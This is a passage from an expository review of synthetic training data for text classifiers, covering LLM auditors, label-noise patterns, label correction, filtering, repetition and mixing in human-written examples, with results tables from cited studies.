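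The synthetic reviews are also much longer. They have a median of 122 words, against 20 and 38 words in the two real collections. In the test, the auditor's errors changed with the number of topics, which tended to rise with length:

| Topics in the real review | Average words | Right labels accepted | Added topics rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 61% | 90% |
| 2 | 35 | 72% | 88% |
| 3 | 55 | 71% | 74% |
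| 4 or more | 110 | 74% | 74% |

Aperstein and Apartsin suggest that in a longer text, the auditor has more evidence for a real topic but can more easily mistake an invented one for something the review discusses. Using 74% for both rates in the formula turns the strict auditor's 42% into 33% instead of 53%. The 33% isn't a better estimate, because the last column covers added topics but not reversed sentiments, but it shows that the result depends heavily on which real reviews one uses to measure the auditor's errors.

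Human annotators also found errors that the lenient auditor had missed in synthetic text. In the quarter of the human-checked sample with the highest audit scores, the auditor had accepted almost every sentiment, but the annotators couldn't find the topic at all for 21% of the labels. Any wrong sentiments would raise this error rate further. On real reviews, only 12% of the accepted labels were wrong. Part of the difference is expected, because more of the synthetic labels were wrong before the audit.

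Some of the apparent auditor errors may be the annotators' own, but correcting for their mistakes would not bring the 38% anywhere near 81%.

The audit scores were still useful for ranking. The annotators found the requested topic for 55% of the labels in the lowest-scoring quarter of the sample and 79% in the highest-scoring quarter. A developer can therefore use the scores to decide which texts to discard first, even if the scores give a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

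People can estimate the share of correct labels more safely by checking two random samples of the synthetic data, one of labels the auditor accepted and one of labels it rejected. If the auditor accepts 58% of the labels, and people confirm 60% of the accepted ones and 10% of the rejected ones, the estimated share of correct labels is $0.58 \times 0.60 + 0.42 \times 0.10 = 0.39$. This calculation uses no error rates from other texts, but it depends on the human readers being right.

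### Scoring real texts as well

An auditor's approval rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Cui and Wang trained open 13-billion-parameter models on ten examples of a task and had them generate thousands more. They then asked ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) whether each of 200 generated examples was coherent and logically sound, and did the same for real examples from the task's original dataset:

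| Task | Generated examples approved | Real examples approved |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Programming tasks | 80.5% | 93.0% |

ChatGPT rejected 38% of the generated commonsense questions, but it also rejected 35% of the real ones, which suggests that most of the rejections reflect its standard or its mistakes rather than faults in the generated questions. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 12.5-point gap for the programming tasks is probably real, even though the approval rate was higher than for the commonsense questions.

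Cui and Wang divide ChatGPT's approval rate for generated commonsense questions by its rate for real ones and report that the generated questions reach 95.4% of the real ones' quality. This figure equals the share of generated questions that are sound only if all the real questions are sound and ChatGPT rejects every faulty one. In the correction formula, the real questions provide a sensitivity of 65%, but the specificity is unknown. If ChatGPT accepted half of all faulty questions, the same approval rates would mean that only 80% of the generated questions were sound.

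An auditor therefore needs to be tested on faulty examples as well as good ones. The course-review test included both, but its texts were too different from the synthetic reviews. Adding errors to synthetic texts whose labels people have confirmed would avoid that problem, although these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

When Cui and Wang ran the generated programming solutions on test cases, only 46.9% passed. This is compatible with the 80.5% approval rate, because a clear task can come with a wrong solution. Running a program is more objective than having a model judge it, but a language model wrote the test cases, so some correct solutions may have failed a faulty test.

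### Combining the checks with human inspection

Kang and colleagues tested whether such checks help people who inspect the texts themselves. Their tool, INSPECTOR, showed each text with its fluency, grammar and label scores, and the label GPT-3.5 would choose. It also grouped texts by the edit that produced them, such as a deleted word or a swapped letter, and by linguistic features of the original, such as a negation. Users could approve a whole group at once.

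Fifteen students looked for texts that still had the right label among 613 film-review sentences and 763 tweets that a program had altered by editing words, characters, punctuation and emojis. Each student worked on one dataset with INSPECTOR and on the other with a version that lacked these aids, spending up to 20 minutes on each.

| Dataset | Correct texts found without the aids | With INSPECTOR | Accuracy of judgements, without → with |
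|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 | 277 | 88% → 85.3% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 63 | 259 | 89.1% → 90.0% |

With INSPECTOR, the students found three to four times as many texts in the same time, and neither change in accuracy was statistically significant. At least some of the gain came from approving texts in groups. Eleven of the 15 students did this, usually after reading a few examples, so they did not read every text they approved. If 14.7% of the approved film-review texts were misjudged, the set of 277 would include about 41 errors, compared with about 10 in the set of 82.

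Students rated grouping by edit most useful, at 4.5 out of 7 on average. The quality scores and GPT-3.5's predictions each received 4.3, and grouping by linguistic features received only 1.9. Grouping by edit probably suits word-level methods especially well, because the program records exactly which change it made, unlike a language model that rewrites a whole sentence, and because some changes, such as adding a neutral emoji, rarely affect the label.

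The students' comments also show how a score can mislead. One student felt more confident approving a text when its fluency and grammar scores were both high. Relying on these scores helps catch garbled text but not a deleted "not", which leaves both scores high.

Every student found at least one aid useful, but no aid was useful to all of them. Kang and colleagues conclude that no single technique removes the need for human inspection. The ratings support this only indirectly, because the study never compared the students with an aid working alone. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one might label these short texts more accurately. The course-review results still give a reason to keep people involved. Two much newer auditors differed by 16 points on the same corpus, and human readers were needed to show how far off the lenient one was.

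## What flawed examples do to the models trained on them

Human readers can count the wrong labels in a generated training set, but the count alone doesn't predict how well a classifier trained on the set will work. A classifier can tolerate many scattered errors, because the right label still outnumbers each wrong one. Fewer errors can do more harm if they consistently replace one label with the same wrong one.

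### The same 120 errors in two patterns

Suppose that a developer asks a generator for 300 texts expressing intent A and 100 expressing intent B. All the texts for B are right, but 40% of the texts for A, 120 in all, really express B. The set then has 400 texts and a noise rate of 30%. For comparison, take the same 400 texts with correct labels and switch the labels of a random 30% of each intent's texts, which also makes 120 errors:

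| What the text expresses | Errors in one direction: labelled A | Labelled B | Errors spread evenly: labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (180 texts) | 180 | 0 | 126 | 54 |
| B (220 texts) | 120 | 100 | 66 | 154 |

A classifier that can recognise texts expressing B, but can't tell which of them are mislabelled, will learn the label they carry most often. In the first set, 120 of these texts are labelled A and 100 are labelled B, so the classifier will label real requests for B as A. In the second set, the right label is the most common one for both intents, so the classifier can learn both despite the 120 errors.

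More data of the same kind doesn't help, since ten times as many texts would give 1,200 wrong labels and 1,000 right ones. It helps to ask for as many texts for B as for A, because 300 right labels would then outnumber the 120 wrong ones. The damage in this example therefore comes from the combination of one-sided errors and unequal numbers of texts.

Mislabelled texts often have something in common. For example, the mislabelled texts that GPT-3 generated for the topic of topping up by card were complaints about failed top-ups, and they often mentioned a card. A classifier trained on them could learn to mislabel only the complaints that mention a card and still label the rest correctly.

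In the table of label probabilities $T_{ij}$ for class-dependent noise, the right label is still the most common one for class $i$ as long as $T_{ii}$ is larger than every other entry in its row. With $c$ classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, this holds for any noise rate below $1 - 1/c$, which is 89% for nine classes. If all the errors in a class carry the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

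### Half the labels wrong

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, tested several patterns on a task with nine classes. Each of the 1,749 training sentences mentions two things, and the label names the relation between them, such as cause and effect or part and whole. The sentences were real, and only the labels varied:

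| Source of the wrong labels | Right training labels | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the other eight relations | 50% | 65.1% |
| Dependent on the features of each sentence | 50% | 59.8% |
| Always one particular other relation | 50% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | 51.6% |
| 164 labelling rules written by experts | 84% | 84.1% |

The first and third rows have the same noise rate but differ by 24 points. When errors are spread evenly, each wrong label appears on only about 6% of a class's sentences, while the right label appears on 50%. In the third row, one wrong label is as common as the right one.

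The labels from Llama, an open model from 2024, did an intermediate amount of harm. Llama mislabelled some relations far more often than others, and it tended to confuse relations that really are similar. Other language models confused the same relations, so having a second model vote on the labels might correct fewer errors than hoped.

Llama 3.1 70B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B both labelled just under 58% of the training sentences correctly, but BERT scored 60.3% when trained on the smaller model's labels and 54.8% when trained on the larger model's. A plausible explanation is that the two models' errors followed different patterns, although with only 600 test sentences, some of the gap could be due to chance.

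The paper uses "noise ratio" in two senses. In the main text it is the share of wrong labels, such as 16% for the experts' rules. In the appendix it must be the share of right labels. Llama 3 70B's labels have a noise ratio of 91.7% there on a task that sorts financial sentences into two classes, and BERT trained on those labels was right 90.5% of the time. If 91.7% of the labels had been wrong, BERT would have learned to give the opposite of the right answer.

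### Rare classes and unstable predictions

Easy tasks can hide the damage. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, had two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, label real texts for four tasks. They then trained RoBERTa, a small classifier, on these labels or on human ones:

| Task | Human labels | Labels from Qwen2.5 3B | Labels from Qwen2.5 7B |
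|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political stance | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

For film reviews, the source of the labels hardly mattered. For political stance and tweets, the accuracies in the table understate the harm, because both datasets are unbalanced and a classifier can score well by getting the common classes right. Macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell by 19 points on both tasks when the labels came from the 7B model. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both Qwen and the classifiers trained on its labels did badly on the rare classes.

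The predictions also became less stable. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times. With human labels, 82% of the political texts received the same prediction in all five runs, compared with only 30% with the 7B model's labels. Two classifiers with similar accuracy could disagree about many individual texts, which matters if the predictions affect people.

Lu and Smith's results are mixed on whether a larger labelling model reduces the instability, though they conclude that it doesn't. Agreement between runs was worse with the 7B model's labels than with the 3B model's for film reviews and political stance, but better for product categories and tweets.

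They also found that accuracy levelled off earlier with model-assigned labels than with human ones. To explain this, they split a classifier's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx D(P \,\Vert\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P_S \,\Vert\, \hat P)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the true probabilities of the labels for a text, $P_S$ is the probabilities with which the language model assigns them, and $\hat P$ is the probabilities the classifier has learned. $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training data brings $\hat P$ closer to $P_S$, which reduces the second part. The first part stays the same however many texts the language model labels, just as ten times as many texts would not help intent B.

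### Deliberately wrong answers

Wrong answers can also harm models trained to follow instructions. Das and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three instruction datasets and made half of the answers wrong. A program replaced "true" with "false" or one number with another, and GPT-4 rewrote longer answers so that they no longer fitted the question. The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on the original and the corrupted versions.

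In one reported experiment, a corrupted version of Supernatural Instructions, a dataset written by people, trained a worse model than the original. The experiment used only one level of corruption, so it can't show whether a dataset with 5% or 10% wrong answers would cause noticeable harm. The artificial errors may also differ from those a generator makes. Swapping one number for a random one produces scattered mistakes, whereas a generator tends to repeat the same kind.

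In a second experiment, Das and colleagues compared uncorrupted datasets of equal size and concluded that those written by people trained better models. Their own scores only partly support this. The table shows how similar the trained models' answers were to the reference answers in two test collections, where higher is better:

| Training data | Written by | FLAN 2021 | Instructions in the Wild |
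|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0.339 | 0.424 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | 0.304 | 0.638 |
| Supernatural Instructions | People | 0.229 | 0.281 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 0.132 | 0.244 |

Cleaned Alpaca beat one of the two human datasets on the first test and both on the second. Self-Instruct, in which about half the examples have a fault, came last on both. These results fit the idea that errors do harm, but the datasets also differ in their topics, style and length of answers, any of which could affect similarity to a reference.

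### Correcting the labels

If wrong labels are the problem, correcting them should help most, and two early experiments found large gains from doing so. When Chung and colleagues replaced the wrong labels in the most varied of their GPT-3 datasets, the accuracy of classifiers trained on that data rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points. The accuracy advantage of the most varied data over the least varied grew from 9.4 points to 17.8.

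Checking every text by hand is expensive, so Chung and colleagues also tried correcting a sample of 90, 180 or 270 texts. From the corrected sample, they trained a simple classifier for each label and used it to score the remaining texts. The final score gave the requested label some extra weight:

$$\text{final score} = 0.3 \times \text{requested} + 0.7 \times \text{classifier score},$$

where "requested" is 1 for the label in the prompt and 0 for the others. Suppose that a tweet requested as joy has a classifier score of 0.2 for joy and 0.7 for love. The final scores are 0.44 and 0.49, so the tweet becomes an example of love. With 180 checked texts, the trained classifiers became more accurate than GPT-3 itself when it classified texts from a few examples.

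For requests to chatbots, Sahu and colleagues corrected the labels of texts from different sources. On Banking77, a classifier trained on only ten real examples per intent was right 83.4% of the time, and adding generated texts had these effects:

| Source of the added texts | With the original labels | With corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 79.3% | 88.5% |
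| Largest GPT-3 | 83.6% | 88.9% |

Once the labels were right, the smallest GPT-3 model's texts were almost as useful as the largest model's. The smaller model's main fault was therefore writing texts for the wrong intent. Word-level edits gained little from correction, probably because they stay so close to the originals that they add little new wording.

Correction helped most on datasets with similar intents. When the largest GPT-3 model generated the texts, correction added 5 points on Banking77 and nearly 7 on HWU64, but only about 1 on CLINC150 and SNIPS.

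In nearly all cases, an oracle classifier corrected the labels in these experiments, and no person corrected any. The corrected labels therefore contain information from thousands of real examples. People could supply the same information by reading the texts, but they would also make mistakes when choosing among 77 similar banking intents.

Ye and colleagues tried to correct labels without human help. Their method identifies texts that are unusually far from others with the same label and finds alternative labels among similar texts. A second model then learns to choose between them. For the relation labels from Llama 3 70B, this raised accuracy from 51.6% to 64.3%. Even when one wrong label was as common as the right one, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 59.6%.

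However, the method needs an estimate of the noise rate. Ye and colleagues set it to 50% for this task, which was almost exactly right. A developer would first have to check a sample by hand to estimate the rate. For sorting messages into 20 discussion groups, the method raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.7%, but Llama reached 74.0% when it classified the test messages directly.

### Choosing which labels to check

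Lu and Smith tested one way to spend a small budget for human labels. They ranked the 7B model's labels by uncertainty and replaced the most uncertain ones with human labels. The trained classifiers became slightly better on film reviews but slightly worse on the other three tasks, probably because a model can make systematic mistakes with high confidence, which a ranking by uncertainty misses.

Lu and Smith got much better results with another test, in which they asked the model to label each text several times with different examples in the prompt and used the human label whenever the answers disagreed. For political stance, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% reached with human labels alone. It also raised the share of stable predictions from 30% to 82%, the same as with human labels, although Lu and Smith write in their introduction that neither repair reduced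 the instability.

The two tests may have used different numbers of human labels, which would give an advantage to the one that used more. Lu and Smith point out that asking several times also multiplies the cost of labelling.

### Removing texts that fit no label

Chung and colleagues found that removing out-of-scope texts helped much less than correcting labels. They trained a filter on hand-marked texts for the four tasks where at least five of those texts were out of scope. The filter slightly improved label accuracy in some datasets and reduced variety, but classifiers trained on the filtered data did not consistently improve.

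Out-of-scope texts may still be harmful. They were rare outside the emotion task, so removing them there could not change much. The filter for clickbait headlines had only five examples to learn from. Chung and colleagues also suspect that the filters removed some useful texts near the boundary between two classes. The comparison with label correction is also unequal, because the 14.4-point gain came from checking every text, while the filters generalised from a small sample.

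An ordinary accuracy test can also miss the main harm, because every text in it belongs to one of the classes. CLINC150 is an exception, as it includes requests that fit none of its 150 intents. Sahu and colleagues trained a classifier on real examples, and it recognised 50% of these requests. When they added texts generated by the largest GPT-3 model to the training data, it recognised only 27%, though it became more accurate on requests that did fit an intent.

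Correcting the labels raised the figure from 27% to 41%, because many of the generated texts fitted none of the intents and were relabelled as such. Word-level edits also lowered the figure, to 44%, so part of the drop may come from adding more texts for the 150 intents. With either cause, a chatbot acts on requests it should decline.

### Good and bad subsets of the course reviews

The course reviews show what happens when a developer discards texts instead of correcting them. Aperstein and Apartsin ranked all 10,000 reviews by the share of sentiments that the lenient auditor accepted, and trained BERT on different parts of the ranking. They tested the results on real student feedback, with sentiment scored as −1, 0 or 1. The error is the average squared difference from the human label, over eight training runs:

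| Training set | Reviews | Average share of sentiments accepted | Error on real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 2,500 | 100% | 0.389 |
| Better half | 5,000 | 91% | 0.356 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 59% | 0.411 |
| All reviews | 10,000 | 58% | 0.351 |
| Worst quarter | 2,500 | 4% | 0.710 |

Training on the worst quarter doubled the error. Training on the better half worked about as well as using the whole corpus and clearly better than using a random half. The auditor's scores were therefore good enough to select training data, even though the auditor had greatly overestimated the share of correct labels.

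The model trained on the best quarter of the reviews did worse than the one trained on the better half, even though the auditor had approved every sentiment in the best quarter. The probable reason is that it saw only half as many reviews. The model trained on the full corpus, which included the worst quarter, did as well as the one trained on the better half, so bad examples did far less harm when mixed with good ones. Aperstein and Apartsin did not test removing only the worst quarter.

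Filtering helped with sentiment but not with finding topics, as one would expect from a filter that scores sentiments. For topics, training on the better half, the random half or the full corpus gave nearly the same results, and only training on the worst quarter did noticeably worse.

The subsets could differ in more than their labels, so Aperstein and Apartsin also compared 3,441 pairs of reviews. Each pair had one review with a high audit score and one with a low score, matched in topics, mix of sentiments, length and formality. Training on the high-scoring reviews gave an error of 0.412, compared with 0.519 for the low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring reviews gave the lower error in all three training runs. Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the difference to the labels alone, but clearer writing may have contributed, because an auditor also accepts a sentiment more readily when the review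 states it plainly.

Wrong labels distort test scores as well as training. When Aperstein and Apartsin tested a topic classifier on synthetic reviews, its F1 score was 0.276 on the full test set and 0.307 on the reviews whose topics the auditor had confirmed. The lower score therefore partly reflects faults in the test set. A developer who tests only on generated data may mistake the generator's errors for the classifier's.

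### New text or just more training?

A gain from augmentation doesn't prove that the generated texts taught the classifier anything new. A larger training set also means more training, and repeating the real examples has the same effect. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, checked this with patents on assistive technology, which carry labels from a list of 64. Six small open models wrote between 22,000 and 28,000 new texts each, starting from only 165 real patents. These are the F1 scores of BERT-for-Patents, a classifier already adapted to patent language:

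| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 |
| With back-translations | 0.182 |
| With word-level edits | 0.354 |
| With about 16,500 rephrasings | 0.673 |
| The 165 real patents, repeated to match the size of the augmented set | 0.678 |
| With texts from the best generator | 0.702 |

Repetition alone produced 96% of the improvement. The remaining 0.024 is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance.

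Repetition can help so much because it gives the classifier more training. The classifier was updated after every 16 texts and made at most ten passes through the data. With 165 patents, that comes to at most about 110 updates, which is very few for a task with 64 labels. With 25,000 texts, a single pass gives nearly 1,600. The low score of 0.120 therefore mainly shows that the classifier had hardly begun to learn.

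The number of texts also explains why paraphrasing appeared to fail. Training on about 400 paraphrases of the same patents gave an F1 score of zero. Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that 165 documents offer too little variety to paraphrase, but that can't be the whole reason, because training on their 16,500 rephrasings of the same documents gave a score of 0.673.

A second classifier, ModernBERT, gave a very different result. It scored 0.314 with the real patents, 0.354 when they were repeated and 0.622 with generated texts, so most of its gain came from the new texts. These figures are less certain because a numerical fault affected some of the runs. The paper is also a rough draft, and one sentence still contains both "recover" and "do not recover" as alternative wordings.

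In earlier work on intents, repetition had no such effect. Sahu and colleagues kept the full training data for most intents and reduced the rest to ten real examples each. Accuracy on the reduced intents was:

| Dataset | Ten real examples | Repeated | With texts from the largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| SNIPS | 78.4% | 79.3% | 96.5% |

Here the classifier already had thousands of examples of the other intents, so it was not short of training, and repeating ten sentences did not help, though new wording did. Together, the two studies suggest that repetition mainly helps when training would otherwise be too short. Any study of augmentation could include a test with repeated examples, which is easy to run and separates the effect of longer training from that of new wording.

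Generated patents helped less when more real ones were available. With 781 real patents, the score was 0.750 with word-level edits and 0.756 with generated texts. With all 9,566, the best augmented set raised the score only from 0.876 to 0.883.

Differences in dataset size can also obscure which texts are best for training. With 165 real patents, the less a generated set resembled real patents, the better the classifier trained on it (a correlation of 0.95). This was because the sets that least resembled real patents were 50 to 70 times larger than the paraphrase sets, which stayed closer to the originals. With 1,409 real patents, where size mattered less, the sets closest to real patents did best (a correlation of −0.73).

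Usefulness also depends on the task, as it did for Gemini's Fongbe sentences. The texts that improved patent classification lowered a search system's ranking score by 25 to 37% when Yousefiramandi and Cooney added them to the collection it searched. Most of the texts were written like summaries or lists of questions instead of patents, but keeping only those in patent style did not solve the problem.

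### Tasks on which people disagree

Generated data seems less useful for subjective tasks. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues that ranked text classification tasks by subjectivity and found this pattern. Lu and Smith's results partly agree, since model-assigned labels did more harm for political stance and offensive tweets than for film reviews. But those two datasets also have rare classes, and the largest loss, 30 points with the 3B model's labels, was for product categories, which involve little subjective judgement.

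Das and colleagues studied judgements directly. In one collection, people and GPT-3 had chosen which of two sentences expressed a feeling more strongly. In another, people and several language models had chosen the better of two answers. A RoBERTa classifier trained on either kind of choice then tried to predict both kinds:

| Trained on the choices of | First collection: people's choices | First collection: model's choices | Second collection: people's choices | Second collection: models' choices |
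|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Language models | 34% | 66% | 69% | 75% |

Training on a model's choices lowered scores for predicting people's choices by 15 points in the first collection and 11 in the second. In the first collection, GPT-3's choices were also much easier to predict than people's, partly because GPT-3 relied more on single emotional words, a simple rule that a small classifier can learn.

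A classifier's performance on generated labels is therefore a poor sign of the labels' quality. A classifier that predicts 66% of GPT-3's choices looks better than one that predicts 49% of people's, but it has learned GPT-3's preferences instead of people's. On subjective tasks, people also disagree with each other, which limits how accurately any classifier can predict a single person's label. The language models in this experiment are from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may judge more like people.

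### Mixing in a little human data

A small number of human-written examples can correct some of the problems with generated data. Ashok and May used GPT-3.5 to generate training data for eight datasets, four on checking claims against a text and four on answering questions about a text. They replaced more and more of the human examples with generated ones, keeping each training set the same size, and trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, on each mixture.

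Models performed only slightly worse when up to 90% of the human examples were replaced with generated ones, but performance dropped considerably when the last 10% were replaced too. The training set had 5,000 examples in most cases, and including just 125 written by people gave reliably better results than including none. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 generated the examples and Mistral 7B was the model trained.

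To compare the value of the two kinds of data, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the performance $y$ of models trained on $x$ generated examples:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x.$$

On such a curve, every doubling of the data adds the same amount. If a doubling adds 2 points and 200 human examples add 6, the human examples are worth three doublings, such as going from 2,000 to 16,000 generated examples. On one of the claim-checking datasets, 200 human examples were worth more than 17,000 generated ones. On a question-answering dataset about fairy tales, they were worth roughly 200,000. The larger figure depends on extending the curve far beyond the data, and Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally.

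Since 200 human examples replace at least 17,000 generated ones, each human example replaces at least 85 and is worth buying as long as it costs less than 85 times as much as a generated one. Ashok and May give a ratio of 73 but reverse it, as if the generated example had to be the more expensive one.

Some of this value may arise because the test questions came from the same collections as the human training examples and share their style. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did and copied more words from the text. Some scoring methods require an exact match with the reference answer. A hundred human examples may be enough to teach a model how long an answer should be, which would improve its scores even if it understood the texts no better. Ashok and May did not test their models on human examples from other sources.

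Mixing real and generated texts also worked best in the patent experiments. With the total number of training texts fixed, both classifiers did best when 20 to 30% of the texts were real, which meant repeating each of the 165 real patents dozens of times. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.704 with this mixture and 0.290 with generated texts alone. All versions also used about 2,000 further real patents to set the threshold for each label, so a developer with only 165 real patents might do worse.

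Another option is to train on generated data first and on real data afterwards, so that the real examples have the last word. For the course reviews, Aperstein and Apartsin compared the two kinds of data and this combination on two collections of real feedback. The scores are F1 for finding topics:

| Training data | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews only | 0.402 | 0.448 |
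| Real feedback only | 0.767 | 0.751 |
| Synthetic reviews, then real feedback | 0.784 | 0.753 |

The synthetic reviews did no harm in this order, despite their many wrong labels, but they added little. The gain of 0.017 in the first collection is within the variation between training runs, and the gain in the second is practically zero. But both collections had at least 1,900 real examples for training, so the comparison can't show how much synthetic reviews would help a university that has labelled only a few dozen.
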